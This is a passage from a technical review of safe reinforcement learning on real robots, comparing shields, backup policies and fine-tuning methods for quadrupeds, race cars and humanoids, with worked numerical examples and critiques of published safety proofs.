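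### A different bound on the model error

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) returned to the real A1 with a new assumption, which limits the size of the model error $h$ itself to $h^{\top}P_kh\le\kappa$, where $P_k$ is the teacher's distance matrix. This allows a steady push and even a sudden change, as long as the error stays small. With the paper's settings for the A1, however, the assumption holds only if the forward speed after one step is within 0.018 metres per second of the model's prediction. The slipping foot in the earlier example causes an error of 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds that limit.

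The robot can also monitor whether the assumption holds. At each step, the teacher compares the robot's new state with the model's prediction. If the error exceeds the bound, it adds a correcting acceleration. This only partly solves the problem of verification, because it detects an error only after it has happened and assumes that the next error will be similar. The next error is least likely to be similar when a foot lands or slips.

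The published settings do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, although Mao and colleagues state that they do, so the guarantee does not cover the hardware experiment as described. The proof covers the region within 0.3 of the teacher's target point, measured as a fraction of the safety limits. With the takeover boundary at 0.6, the teacher starts 0.42 from the target, outside that region. Another part of the appendix puts the boundary at 0.3. The teacher then starts inside the region, but the condition for returning control to the student fails because it requires 0.77 to be less than 0.49.

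Computing the gain quickly enough was another problem. The controller ran 30 times a second, or once every 33 milliseconds. The standard solver took 49 milliseconds on a desktop and 138 on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer suitable for robots. The group wrote a faster solver that took 14 milliseconds on the desktop and 36 on the Orin.

The student now had separate replay buffers for its own experience and the teacher's. The teacher's share of each training batch was meant to grow as the robot neared its safety limits, but in the simulated Go2 experiment the settings raised it only from about 5% at the target to 6% at the edge of the envelope. Most of any benefit there must have come from including the teacher's examples, rather than from varying their share.

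On the real A1, the group switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20, and a video shows that the student had learned to walk safely by episode 20. Other videos show the robot, with the teacher on, withstanding kicks, sideways pushes and a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back. The permitted speed deviation was 0.6 metres per second, up from 0.35 in the 2024 test, so the limits were easier to stay within.

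### Failure counts from a forest

The group reported its first failure counts from a real robot in August 2026. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) tested a system called CogRun on a quadruped in a forest, with all the learning done on the robot's own computer. They do not describe any pretraining in simulation, so the experiment tests the shield and the learning method more than it tests simulation-trained policies.

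CogRun uses $V$ to make the change of control more gradual. Before any takeover, it mixes the network's action with an average of relevant teacher actions from the replay buffer. The teacher's share equals $V$, capped at 1. At $V=0.66$, as in the table's second row, past teacher actions would supply 66% of the command.

The group compared four systems over 20 consecutive episodes each. Runtime Learning Machine is another of the group's earlier systems, and model predictive shielding comes from other researchers.

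| System | Lost balance | Collided | Completed the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 11 (printed as 118) |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 10 |

CogRun's only incomplete run and one of Real-DRL's ended in terrain the robot could not cross. The robot fell or collided in 9 of Real-DRL's 20 episodes, although the Real-DRL paper describes the method as having assured safety. The forest was more difficult than the indoor floor used in that paper's tests, but Real-DRL's teacher was meant to handle unpredictable terrain.

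CogRun's teacher combines a route planner with the controller from Real-DRL, so the better result does not come from a new balancing controller alone. The gradual mixing may have helped, but the forest test did not include a version of CogRun without it. With no falls or collisions in 20 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per episode at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the episodes were independent, but they came from one learner whose policy kept changing.

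## Race cars: falling back on the policy trained in simulation

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulation-trained policy itself as the backup, whereas the quadruped shields handed control to something engineers had built separately from the learner, such as a recovery policy or a verified controller. The algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, called the prior, and keeps one copy fixed as the backup while the learner tries to improve on the prior. The ETH Zurich group tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car.

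Many backup policies only stop the robot, but a prior can do the task, even if slowly. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a target half the usual size. SOOPER fell back on a policy trained with the larger target. SAILR, another method, started from the same pretrained policy but fell back on hand-written braking. Both stayed within their cost limit, and SOOPER learned faster. The two methods also differ in how they decide to intervene, so the backup may explain only part of the difference in learning speed.

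### The test before each action

SOOPER keeps damage separate from reward by setting a budget on expected cost. Here $c$ is the cost of a step and $d$ is the budget for an episode. The learner may carry out its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d,\qquad c_{<t}=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau).$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and the prior policy takes every action after that. *Protective Policy Transfer* used a similar test that considered one more action followed by the protective policy, but it did not include the cost so far.

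The estimate comes from a world model, here a group of neural networks that each predict the next state. Their average prediction after $n$ episodes is $\mu_n$, and the spread of their predictions, $\sigma_n$, measures the model's uncertainty. Ideally, the shield would calculate the prior's cost under the worst model that fits the data. That calculation is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues use the average model and add a charge for uncertainty:

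$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right].$$

The sum starts with the proposed action in the current state, and the prior chooses every later action. A proposal can fail the test because the model predicts a collision or because the model was trained on too little similar driving.

In a made-up episode with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 10, the car brushes a tyre at step 7 and incurs a cost of 6, or $6\times0.9^7\approx2.9$ after discounting.

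| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty charge | Total in the test | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | $0+1\times4=4.0$ | Learner |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | $0+0.59\times9=5.3$ | Learner |
| 8 | 2.9 | 3 | 8 | $2.9+0.43\times11=7.6$ | Learner |
| 10 | 2.9 | 6 | 16 | $2.9+0.35\times22=10.5$ | Prior |

At step 10 the total exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. The rule as printed would repeat the test at each later step, but in the safety proof the prior policy keeps control until the episode ends.

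Discounting makes the test more lenient as an episode goes on. If no cost has accrued by step 30, the shield in this example would accept an estimate of up to 236, compared with 13.5 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Training in imagined episodes

After each real episode, SOOPER retrains the world model on all the data so far and then trains the learner on episodes that the model generates. The learner can try reckless driving there without damaging anything. An imagined episode ends at the step where the shield would call the prior, and the learner receives one last reward, a pessimistic estimate $\underline{V}_r$ of what the prior would go on to earn. If that happens at step $k$, the episode's return is

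$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^k\,\underline{V}_r(s_k).$$

Suppose, without discounting, that the learner has earned 10 by the time it reaches the tyres. A tight line between them would trigger a takeover, after which the prior could reliably earn 30, for a total of 40. A slightly wider line stays within the budget and earns another 45, for a total of 55, so the learner comes to choose it. If the wider line earned only 20 more, for a total of 30, the learner would do better to take the tight line and let the prior take over. The fixed penalty on Google's quadruped, by contrast, applied to every takeover, however well the backup would have done.

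The final reward is set low so that, if the model predicts the robot's motion correctly, an imagined return does not overstate what the shielded robot would earn. The learner also gets a bonus for actions whose outcomes the model predicts with high uncertainty, which encourages it to gather useful data. The same uncertainty counts against those actions in the safety test, which limits how far the learner can pursue the bonus. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, both very small and very large bonuses reduced the total reward earned during training.

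### Why takeovers become rarer

In the example above, uncertainty accounts for 16 of the estimated 22 at step 10. If more data reduced that 16 to 4, the total in the test would fall to 6.4 and the learner could carry out the same manoeuvre.

Wendl and colleagues make this precise for the best policy that meets the budget. Early in training, the shield may reject that policy's actions even though they are safe. Let $\delta_c$ be the smallest margin between the budget and the true expected cost of following the best policy for one more step and then handing over. The shield rejects an action only if the extra pessimism uses up this margin. By Markov's inequality,

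$$\Pr[\text{takeover at step }t]\le\min\left\{\frac{\nu_n\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t]}{\delta_c},\,1\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the discounted uncertainty along the predicted path and $\nu_n=\lambda(2+\lambda)$. If the numerator is 1 and the margin is 2, the prior takes over at most half the time. Halving the uncertainty lowers the limit to a quarter.

This bound applies to the best policy, which the learner has not yet found. The prior takes over from the learner less often as training proceeds, because the learner's imagined episodes end early when it drives badly. Takeovers fell during training in simulated tests with the pole and a race car. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner kept incurring high costs because it received no signal that it was triggering the prior. For the real car, they report rewards and costs but no takeover counts.

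A more accurate model cannot make up for a prior that is poor at avoiding cost. Some good policies pass through states from which such a prior could not finish the episode within the budget. The shield always rejects those policies, so SOOPER can find only the best policy among those that let the prior take over safely at every step.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Under the safety theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost is at most $d$ in every training episode. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics of limited complexity and independent Gaussian noise, but its most demanding assumptions are about the model and the prior.

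The model must be calibrated, meaning that the true next state, before noise, always lies within a known multiple of the model's stated uncertainty:

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\sigma_n(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Wendl and colleagues found their uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. For example, if a car never slides in the training data, every network may predict that its tyres will grip. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, used a similar remote-controlled car with a motor powerful enough to make it drift. Neither of their physics models captured the drifting.

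The theorem also sets the uncertainty charge very high:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least as large as the highest possible cost per step, $d_S$ is the number of quantities in the state and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d_S=6$, $\beta_N=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives about 6,800. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 7 to the estimate at a single step. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is a setting that the researchers can vary.

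The prior must also be safe before learning begins. It has to meet the budget under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start, and from any state its expected cost on the real robot must be no higher than the best policy's. A team that trains the prior in simulation therefore needs a reliable limit on the sim-to-real gap. In their simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior under randomised physics and added to its cost wherever the randomised versions predicted different next states. Because the prior is fixed, engineers can test it on the real robot before any learning starts.

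### A gap in the safety proof

Even if all these assumptions hold, the proof fails when chance affects the robot's motion. The test adds the cost incurred so far to the cost expected from now on, so it does not count past risks that happened to turn out well.

Suppose the prior never incurs any cost, the budget is 10, and every action the learner proposes has a 1% chance of causing a crash that costs 900. One such action followed by the prior has an expected cost of 9, which is within the budget, so the shield accepts it. If the car does not crash, its cost so far is still zero, and the shield accepts the same risk at the next step. After 20 steps, the chance of a crash is 18% and the expected cost is about 164, ignoring discounting. The learner's training does not discourage these actions, because the imagined rewards leave out cost.

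The error is in how the proof bounds the cost of episodes in which the prior takes over. It uses an average over everything that could have followed the previous action, but takeovers happen mostly when things have gone badly, so the cost of those episodes is higher than the average. The argument works if nothing is random. With randomness, a sound test would count each accepted action's added risk against the budget, whether or not anything went wrong.

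A second theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that meets the budget. If that policy would earn 100 per episode and the first three training episodes earn 50, 70 and 90, the regret is 90. The theorem states

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi_c^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big)\le O\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\right),$$

where $\bar\pi_n$ is the shielded learner in episode $n$ and $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the limit on average regret. In general, the average is certain to shrink towards zero only if $\Gamma^{7/2}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance along the way. This theorem also repeats the claim that every episode meets the budget,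 so the gap in the safety proof affects it too.

### Three tyres and a remote-controlled car

On the real car, SOOPER had to drive to a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car ran at 60 control steps per second, and a motion-capture system tracked it. Delays made the task harder. On a similar car, Rothfuss and colleagues found a delay of about 80 milliseconds between sending a command and carrying it out, or about five steps at 60 per second.

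The prior was trained in a simulator based on the equations of a car's motion. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. After training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior's reward, and the reported cost stayed within the budget throughout. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, a standard method for learning under a cost limit, which they call an "unsafe baseline" on their project page. CRPO offers no safety guarantee during training.

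A repeat of the test used a prior trained on recordings from the real car. To produce these recordings, the simulation-trained policy drove the car for 25,000 steps, about seven minutes at 60 steps per second, although the paper rounds this to ten. SOOPER again improved on its prior and stayed within the budget over five seeds.

What it means to keep within the budget depends on the cost function:

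$$c_t=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\big[\|x_t-p_i\|<\rho_i\big]\,E_t+\mathbf{1}\big[x_t\notin\mathcal V\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's position, and $p_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the position and radius of tyre $i$. At each step in which the car overlaps a tyre, the cost is the car's kinetic energy $E_t$. A hit at twice the speed therefore has four times the cost, and an overlap that lasts three steps counts three times. Each step outside the arena $\mathcal V$ has a cost of 1.

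The paper gives no numerical cost budget for the car, so its results cannot be used to work out how many collisions are permitted. With a budget of 5, for example, a car that drove cleanly in nine episodes and hit a tyre at a cost of 40 in the tenth would still comply, because its average cost would be 4. Averaging over seeds can also hide a bad run, since four runs at zero and one at 20 also average 4. However, the experiments report undiscounted cost, a stricter measure than the discounted cost in SOOPER's theorem.

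The car may have touched the tyres rarely or never, but we cannot tell from the published averages. Wendl and colleagues list future work that includes limits on the probability of entering particular states. Such a limit could directly express a rule like "almost never touch a tyre".

### A full-size race car without a backup policy

In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) worked with a full-size race car and did not require an already safe policy. Their method, Prior-Informed Adaptation, pretrains a world model in simulation and corrects it with real driving. The simulated data came from simplified equations of motion and from Assetto Corsa, a racing simulator with more realistic cars and tracks. Each recording is labeled with its source so that the model can learn how the sources differ.

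After each real episode, the model trains on a mix of old and new data. In an eight-episode session, the share of new data rises from about 6% after the first episode to 50% after the last.

The car chooses its actions by planning. It imagines several short sequences of actions and scores each one as

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h(\hat r_h-\lambda u_h)+\gamma^H(\bar Q_H-\lambda u_H).$$

The predicted rewards are $\hat r_h$, and $\bar Q_H$ is the average of several critics' estimates of the reward after the plan ends. The penalty $u_h$ measures how much their estimates differ.

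If one plan has a predicted return of 50 and a total disagreement of 8, and another has 46 and 2, their scores at $\lambda=1$ are 42 and 44, so the car follows the second plan. If the first plan's predicted return were 60, the car would follow it despite its uncertainty. SOOPER's shield counts uncertainty towards a cost budget and blocks any action that fails the budget test, however high its predicted reward. Remonda and colleagues' planner has no such cut-off and no backup policy, so it is not a shield.

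The penalty still helped in simulation. On a virtual version of the Silverstone circuit, the car failed 9 times with the penalty and 20 times without it. It drove about 38 miles per failure with the penalty and 8 without.

On the real car, Remonda and colleagues ran four stages of eight episodes each on one oval track. Before the first stage, they collected 11 minutes of data from preset manoeuvres, such as full-throttle acceleration and driving in circles. Each later stage started from a model pretrained on the simulated data and all the real driving data collected so far. They used a conventional model predictive controller (MPC) as a reference.

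| Stage | Real data beforehand | Successful episodes | First success | Fastest valid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min | 3 of 8 | Episode 5 | None |
| 2 | 18 min | 5 of 8 | Episode 2 | 51.43 s |
| 3 | 39 min | 6 of 8 | Episode 1 | 50.18 s |
| 4 | 44 min | 8 of 8 | Episode 1 | 49.55 s |
| MPC | – | All | Episode 1 | 52.47 s |

The final stage's best time was almost three seconds faster than the MPC's. Real driving made up about 1% of the data used to pretrain that stage's model. Eight more episodes of around 50 seconds bring the total time on the car to just over 50 minutes, which fits the paper's claim of less than an hour.

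Ten of the 32 episodes failed. Stage 3 succeeded at its first attempt but later failed twice, so an early success did not mean that the policy was reliable. Even after eight successes in eight attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 31%, if the episodes are independent.

The only stated outer limit is 1 metre off the track. A time was valid only if the car finished without reaching that limit. In the first stage, the car's largest excursion averaged 1.53 metres, and no time was valid even though three episodes counted as successes. In later stages the average was about 0.3 metres. The paper describes no controller that takes over at the limit and doesn't mention a safety driver. The team could evidently stop the car, because they ended one test early for safety. In that test, the model had trained only on real driving, and the car's control was erratic.

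SOOPER could not have used the first-stage policy as its prior, because that policy failed five of its eight episodes. The MPC completed the oval reliably, so it would have been a better candidate for a backup. But a car near the limit of its grip may slide before a backup can correct it, so the MPC would have to take over early enough to prevent the slide. Remonda and colleagues acknowledge that their car can still break its safety limits while it adapts.

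## Fine-tuning on hardware without a shield

Remonda and colleagues' race car improved quickly without a backup policy, but 10 of its 32 episodes failed. Other groups that fine-tuned robots without a shield have limited the damage by training the robot to stand up after falling, hanging it from a robot arm, restricting the movements it can choose, or adjusting the learning algorithm so that the policy does not get worse.

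### Standing up after a fall

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Unitree A1, the quadruped model that Google's group later protected with a shield. Their A1 had no safeguard against falls. After each attempt, a separate reset policy stood the robot back up for the next one.

The learner imitated motion capture of a dog to learn pacing and an artist's animation to learn side-stepping, and it earned reward for matching the poses and speeds. It trained on flat ground in simulation and then on four real surfaces.

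| Surface | Skill | Before fine-tuning | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | Pacing forwards and backwards | Hardly moved forwards, tripped going backwards | Under 2 hours |
| Carpet | Side-stepping | Twitched violently and fell | Under 2.5 hours |
| Doormat with crevices | Side-stepping | Twitched violently and fell | Under 2.5 hours |
| Memory foam, 4 cm thick | Side-stepping | Twitched violently and fell | Under 2.5 hours |

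The times include battery changes and dealing with malfunctions. Afterwards the robot performed each skill reliably.

The learning algorithm, REDQ, extends SAC with ten critics. For each update it draws two of them at random and uses the lower estimate:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\{Q_i(s',a'),\,Q_j(s',a')\}.$$

If one critic values the next step at 12 and the other at 9, the target uses 9. Overestimation therefore affects the target only when both critics overestimate, so the algorithm can make many updates from each real step.

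To train the reset policy, the group dropped a simulated A1, rolled by up to 135 degrees to either side, from about half a metre. They rewarded the policy at first only for turning the robot right side up, and then also for matching a standing pose. It learned to roll over and jump to its feet. On the real robot it succeeded every time, on every surface, without fine-tuning. Unitree's routine was much slower, and less reliable on the foam. People still had to carry the robot back when it left its area, though on the lawn the robot made this less frequent by choosing whichever pacing direction led back towards the start.

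The reset policy starts with a robot that is already down and has time to try again, so its perfect record does not mean that it could have prevented a fall. A body in free fall from a height of 0.3 metres reaches Google's 0.1-metre fall limit in about 0.2 seconds, which is enough time for six or seven actions at 33 actions per second.

The reset policy also does not reduce the impact of a fall. A 12.7-kilogram A1 that drops 0.2 metres releases about 25 joules, while a 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres would release about 550. The experiment shows that an A1 can keep learning despite falls, but Smith and colleagues do not report how many times their robot fell or whether the falls caused the malfunctions.

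### Hanging a humanoid from a robot arm

Humanoids fall more easily than quadrupeds, and researchers often hang them from a fixed frame. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Robot Trains Robot* that such a frame drags the robot about and restricts the movements it can practise. They replaced the frame with a UR5 robot arm, joined by four elastic ropes to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a humanoid 0.56 metres tall that weighs 3.4 kilograms. ToddlerBot walked on a treadmill to stay within the arm's reach.

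A sensor on the arm measures the pull of the ropes, and the arm follows the robot horizontally to let it move freely. The arm also sinks by 2 centimetres over 50,000 control steps, until the ropes carry almost none of the robot's weight. If the robot leans too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and resets the attempt.

The equipment supplies the reward as well. The treadmill speeds up or slows down to keep the robot upright and in place, so its speed $v$ is a good estimate of how fast the robot walks. The reward is

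$$r=\exp\left(-100\,(v-v_{\text{target}})^2\right).$$

An error of 0.05 metres per second earns 0.78, and an error of 0.1 earns 0.37.

The limit on leaning resembles a shield's trigger, but no controller overrides the learner's proposed actions. Instead, the ropes change the physics by bearing some of the robot's weight, and a learner can come to depend on this support. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the reward rose quickly but collapsed in tests with the arm lower. When the arm started low, the robot fell often and gathered poor data. Lowering the arm gradually during training worked best.

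The arm could catch the robot, but it could not stop fine-tuning from ruining the policy. When Hu, Shi and colleagues updated the whole policy network, the robot improved at first and then got much worse. Their own method freezes the network and adjusts only a list of 1,024 numbers, $z$, that stands for the physics of the robot's surroundings. The list sets a scale and a shift for the outputs $h$ of each hidden layer:

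$$h\leftarrow\gamma(z)\odot h+\beta(z).$$

For example, with a scale of 1.1 and a shift of −0.3, an output of 2 becomes 1.9. (Here $\gamma$ is a scale, not the discount factor.) In simulation, the network trained in 1,000 environments with different friction, damping and mass, each with its own $z$. The right values of $z$ for the real world are unknown, so fine-tuning starts from a list that worked well across all the simulated environments. Like the low-rank updates on the jumping quadruped, this method limits how the policy can change.

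After 20 minutes of training, the humanoid walked about twice as fast. In tests at 0.15 metres per second, the vertical force on the arm was 0.95 newtons, compared with 3.65 for the same kind of policy without fine-tuning. ToddlerBot weighs about 33 newtons, so the ropes carried roughly 3% of its weight instead of 11%. The torso also pitched slightly less, but that difference was well within the variation between runs. The ropes stayed on during the tests, so it is unclear how well the robot would walk without them.

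In a second task, the humanoid learned to swing on the ropes in 15 minutes, without any training in simulation. It learned faster when the arm helped or disturbed the swing than when the arm stayed still. The robot hung from the arm throughout, so the task provides little evidence about protection from falls.

Hu, Shi and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it is light enough to run unattended without damaging itself. That makes it convenient for the experiment but a weak test of physical protection. The UR5 can carry only 5 kilograms, so they suggest an industrial arm or a bridge crane for full-size humanoids. Either would limit training to places where it can be installed.

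### Restricting the actions before learning starts

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) builds the protection into the robot's actions. The robot, a Tiago with two arms, a wheeled base and a moving head, needs 17 numbers set at every control step. A learner that explores by varying all 17 at random could easily drive an arm into a table.

SLAC first trains a decoder in a crude simulator. The decoder takes a short code $z$ and controls the robot for 50 steps, or five seconds, using its joint positions and its distance from the furniture. Each part of the code should control one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. The training objective is

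$$\sum_i\Big(I(S^i;Z^i)-\lambda\,I(S^{\neg i};Z^i)\Big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is large if different values of code part $Z^i$ lead to recognisably different outcomes for its own target $S^i$. The second subtracts its effects on everything else, so that changing the camera's part of the code turns the head and leaves the wheels alone.

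The decoder also receives a safety reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}=-0.01\|a\|^2-0.1\|a-a_{\text{prev}}\|^2-0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]-0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{excess force}].$$

The four terms penalise large actions, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force, but do not prohibit them. The penalty for a collision is 0.2, the same as for a change of action with a squared size of 2, and the decoder may still produce either if the movement gains enough reward elsewhere.

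On the real robot, the decoder stays fixed and a new policy learns to choose codes based on camera images. The policy makes only 600 choices in fifty minutes of training, and the first 60 are random. Random motor commands would be dangerous, but each random code produces a movement that the decoder was already trained to generate.

For comparison, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín also trained a policy from scratch on the robot and fine-tuned a simulation-trained policy with RLPD, an existing method. Each method had 50 minutes per task. "Violations" are breaches of the safety constraints during training, and successes are out of ten attempts after training.

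| Task | SLAC: successes | SLAC: violations | RLPD: successes | RLPD: violations | From scratch: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 | 1 | 4 | 34 | 8 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 | 4 | 2 | 37 | 22 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 6 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 9 |

SLAC had 5 violations in total and RLPD had 130. Pretraining in simulation did not make learning on this robot safer for RLPD, which had almost three times as many violations as the policy trained from scratch, which never completed a task. The pretrained policy may have had more because it headed for the table or whiteboard from the start, whereas the untrained one often failed to get close enough to hit it.

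SLAC's low violation count may not be due entirely to its safety reward. The experiments included no version of SLAC without this reward, and the five-second movements could have reduced violations by themselves. The task rewards also penalised collisions and large forces.

Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle, a bin that the simulated whiteboard scene did not contain. The counts are small, but the pattern fits how SLAC was trained. The decoder learned to avoid the objects in its simulator, so the policy had to learn to avoid the bin on the real robot. SLAC has no shield to detect an imminent collision and stop the movement.

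Restricting the actions also restricts what the robot can learn, because it cannot learn a task that needs a movement the decoder cannot produce. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín suggest fine-tuning the decoder along with the policy for more delicate tasks, but the decoder could then lose some of the cautious behavior it learned in simulation.

### Keeping the policy from getting worse

As and colleagues, who described the "downward spiral" in which a critic's errors ruin a working policy, looked for ordinary training settings that prevent it. They did more than 100 training runs on three robots: a Franka arm that picked up a cube using small greyscale images, a Unitree Go1 quadruped that followed joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car that parked at a target.

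Their explanation starts from a known lower bound on how much a single update improves a policy:

$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(A_t-2|\epsilon_t|\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the new policy's action over the old policy's, and $\epsilon_t$ is the critic's error. If the advantage is 1 and the error is 0.2, each step contributes at least 0.6 before discounting. If the error is 0.8, this minimum falls to −0.6, and the bound no longer rules out a decline.

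The critic's error depends on how fast the policy changes. A critic estimates the return of one policy, so every change to the policy makes that estimate slightly out of date. If the policy changes faster than training can correct the critic, policy updates keep relying on wrong estimates.

In a simple made-up model, each critic update removes 10% of the critic's remaining error, and each policy update adds 0.1. If the two alternate, the error just before each policy update settles at 0.9. If the critic gets 20 updates for every policy update, it settles at about 0.014, because the critic has had time to adjust before the policy learns from it.

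This is the idea behind two-timescale learning, in which the critic learns quickly and the policy slowly. The theory usually requires the ratio of the two speeds to shrink towards zero, but As and colleagues keep it fixed, so the theory's guarantee doesn't cover their settings. They update the policy once per 20 critic updates and use a learning rate of 0.00001. In simulation they compared this with rates as high as 0.0003. If step size is proportional to the learning rate, their policy moves up to about 600 times less per episode than one updated at the higher rate after every critic update.

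On all three real robots, the version with slow updates improved steadily, while the version with equally frequent updates and a shared learning rate failed to improve. Both versions began with a "warm start", in which the pretrained policy collects real data before any update, for 20 episodes on the arm and 5 on each of the other robots. Without the warm start, the Go1 and the car did significantly worse, though the arm still learned well. Smith and colleagues had similarly collected 5,000 steps before updating their A1.

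Keeping old data also helps, because the critic's errors are smaller on the data it trained on. For this reason, As and colleagues start by drawing half of each training batch from earlier data and gradually shift to new data only. Old data from the simulator made training more stable, but it has to be phased out eventually because the simulator's physics don't match the real robot's. Data from earlier runs on the real robot also sped up learning.

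With these settings, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts. Each attempt took 250 steps at 60 steps per second, so the total driving time was under a minute and a half.

### How much danger is left

These results measure reward. As and colleagues do not count falls or collisions, and a person still handled resets and safety, so their experiments do not show how much of the danger comes from a deteriorating policy. The closest estimate comes from Daneshmand and colleagues' simulated jumping quadruped. Low-rank updates removed most of the failures that remained under a shield, so for that task, at least, much of the danger came from the way the policy changed.

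A policy that never gets worse during fine-tuning can still be bad from the start. Smith and colleagues' A1 robot fell while side-stepping before it had learned anything on the new surfaces. If a policy keeps falling in 30% of its episodes, it will fall about 15 times in 50 episodes, and exploration noise may cause more falls.

The Tiago results also suggest caution about relying on old data alone. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín gave RLPD data from simulation, which it mixes with new data in much the same way as As and colleagues do, yet it had the most violations. They do not report slowing its policy updates, which might have helped.

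*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a humanoid that carries out its policy's actions without added exploration noise and explores only inside a learned model of its physics. The paper acknowledges that collecting real data "still carries inherent risks" because the policy makes mistakes. Episodes end automatically when measurements pass fixed limits, and human operators stop the robot remotely if, for example, it drifts towards an obstacle.

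The measures therefore address different parts of the risk:

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reset policy | Lost time and human work after a fall | The fall and its impact |
| Supporting arm | Hard falls within the arm's reach | A deteriorating policy, dependence on support, use elsewhere |
| Restricted actions | Violent movements and collisions like those in the simulator | Unfamiliar obstacles, movements the decoder cannot make |
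| Slow updates and retained data | Failures caused by a deteriorating policy | The original policy's mistakes, exploration noise |
| Shield | Failures that it detects in time and its backup can prevent | Late or missed warnings, a deteriorating policy |

A shield is the only one of these methods that can use the robot's own motors to respond to a particular danger before the failure happens. This matters most when a single failure is expensive. For an A1 on grass, a reset policy may be the better choice, because the learner keeps control of every step until the robot falls. Google's backup policy, by contrast, was in control for most of the two-leg balance training, which left the learner little practice. Letting a full-size humanoid fall would be much harder to justify.

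## How interventions change what the policy learns

A shield that frequently takes over also shapes the learner's training data. The learner may learn to avoid danger, copy the backup policy or rely on it, depending on which action engineers record at each intervention and what reward they assign.

### Four ways to record an intervention

Recovery RL records the action that the learner proposed, together with the reward and next state that the shield's action produced. Yang and colleagues at Google do the same but subtract 1 from the reward at every step under the backup policy. Both rules treat the shield as part of the environment, so the learner trains on data in which proposing a dangerous lunge results in a steadying step.

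The Simplex teacher, FARL and SEVI record the executed action as if the learner had chosen it. SOOPER ends the learner's episode at the intervention and adds a final reward, a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would go on to collect. SAILR, which SOOPER was compared with in simulation, also ends the episode there, but with a fixed final reward of −1 (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*). SLowRL's paper does not specify which rule the method follows.

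### One risky proposal under each rule

Suppose a simulation-trained quadruped can either take a careful step, which leads to a return of 0.6, or lunge forward. Its critic learned in simulation that the lunge leads to a return of 1.0. On the real floor the lunge would make the robot fall, so the shield blocks it, and the backup policy takes a steadying step that leads to a return of 0.8.

| What the data contains | Value the learner gives the lunge | What it proposes next time |
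|---|---|---|
| Lunge, return 0.8 | 0.8 | Lunge |
| Lunge, return 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.1 | 0.7 | Lunge |
| Lunge, return 0.8 minus a penalty of 1 | −0.2 | Careful step |
| Steadying step, return 0.8 | Still 1.0 | Lunge |
| Lunge, end of episode, final reward −1 | −1 | Careful step |
| Lunge, end of episode, final reward 0.7 | 0.7 | Lunge |

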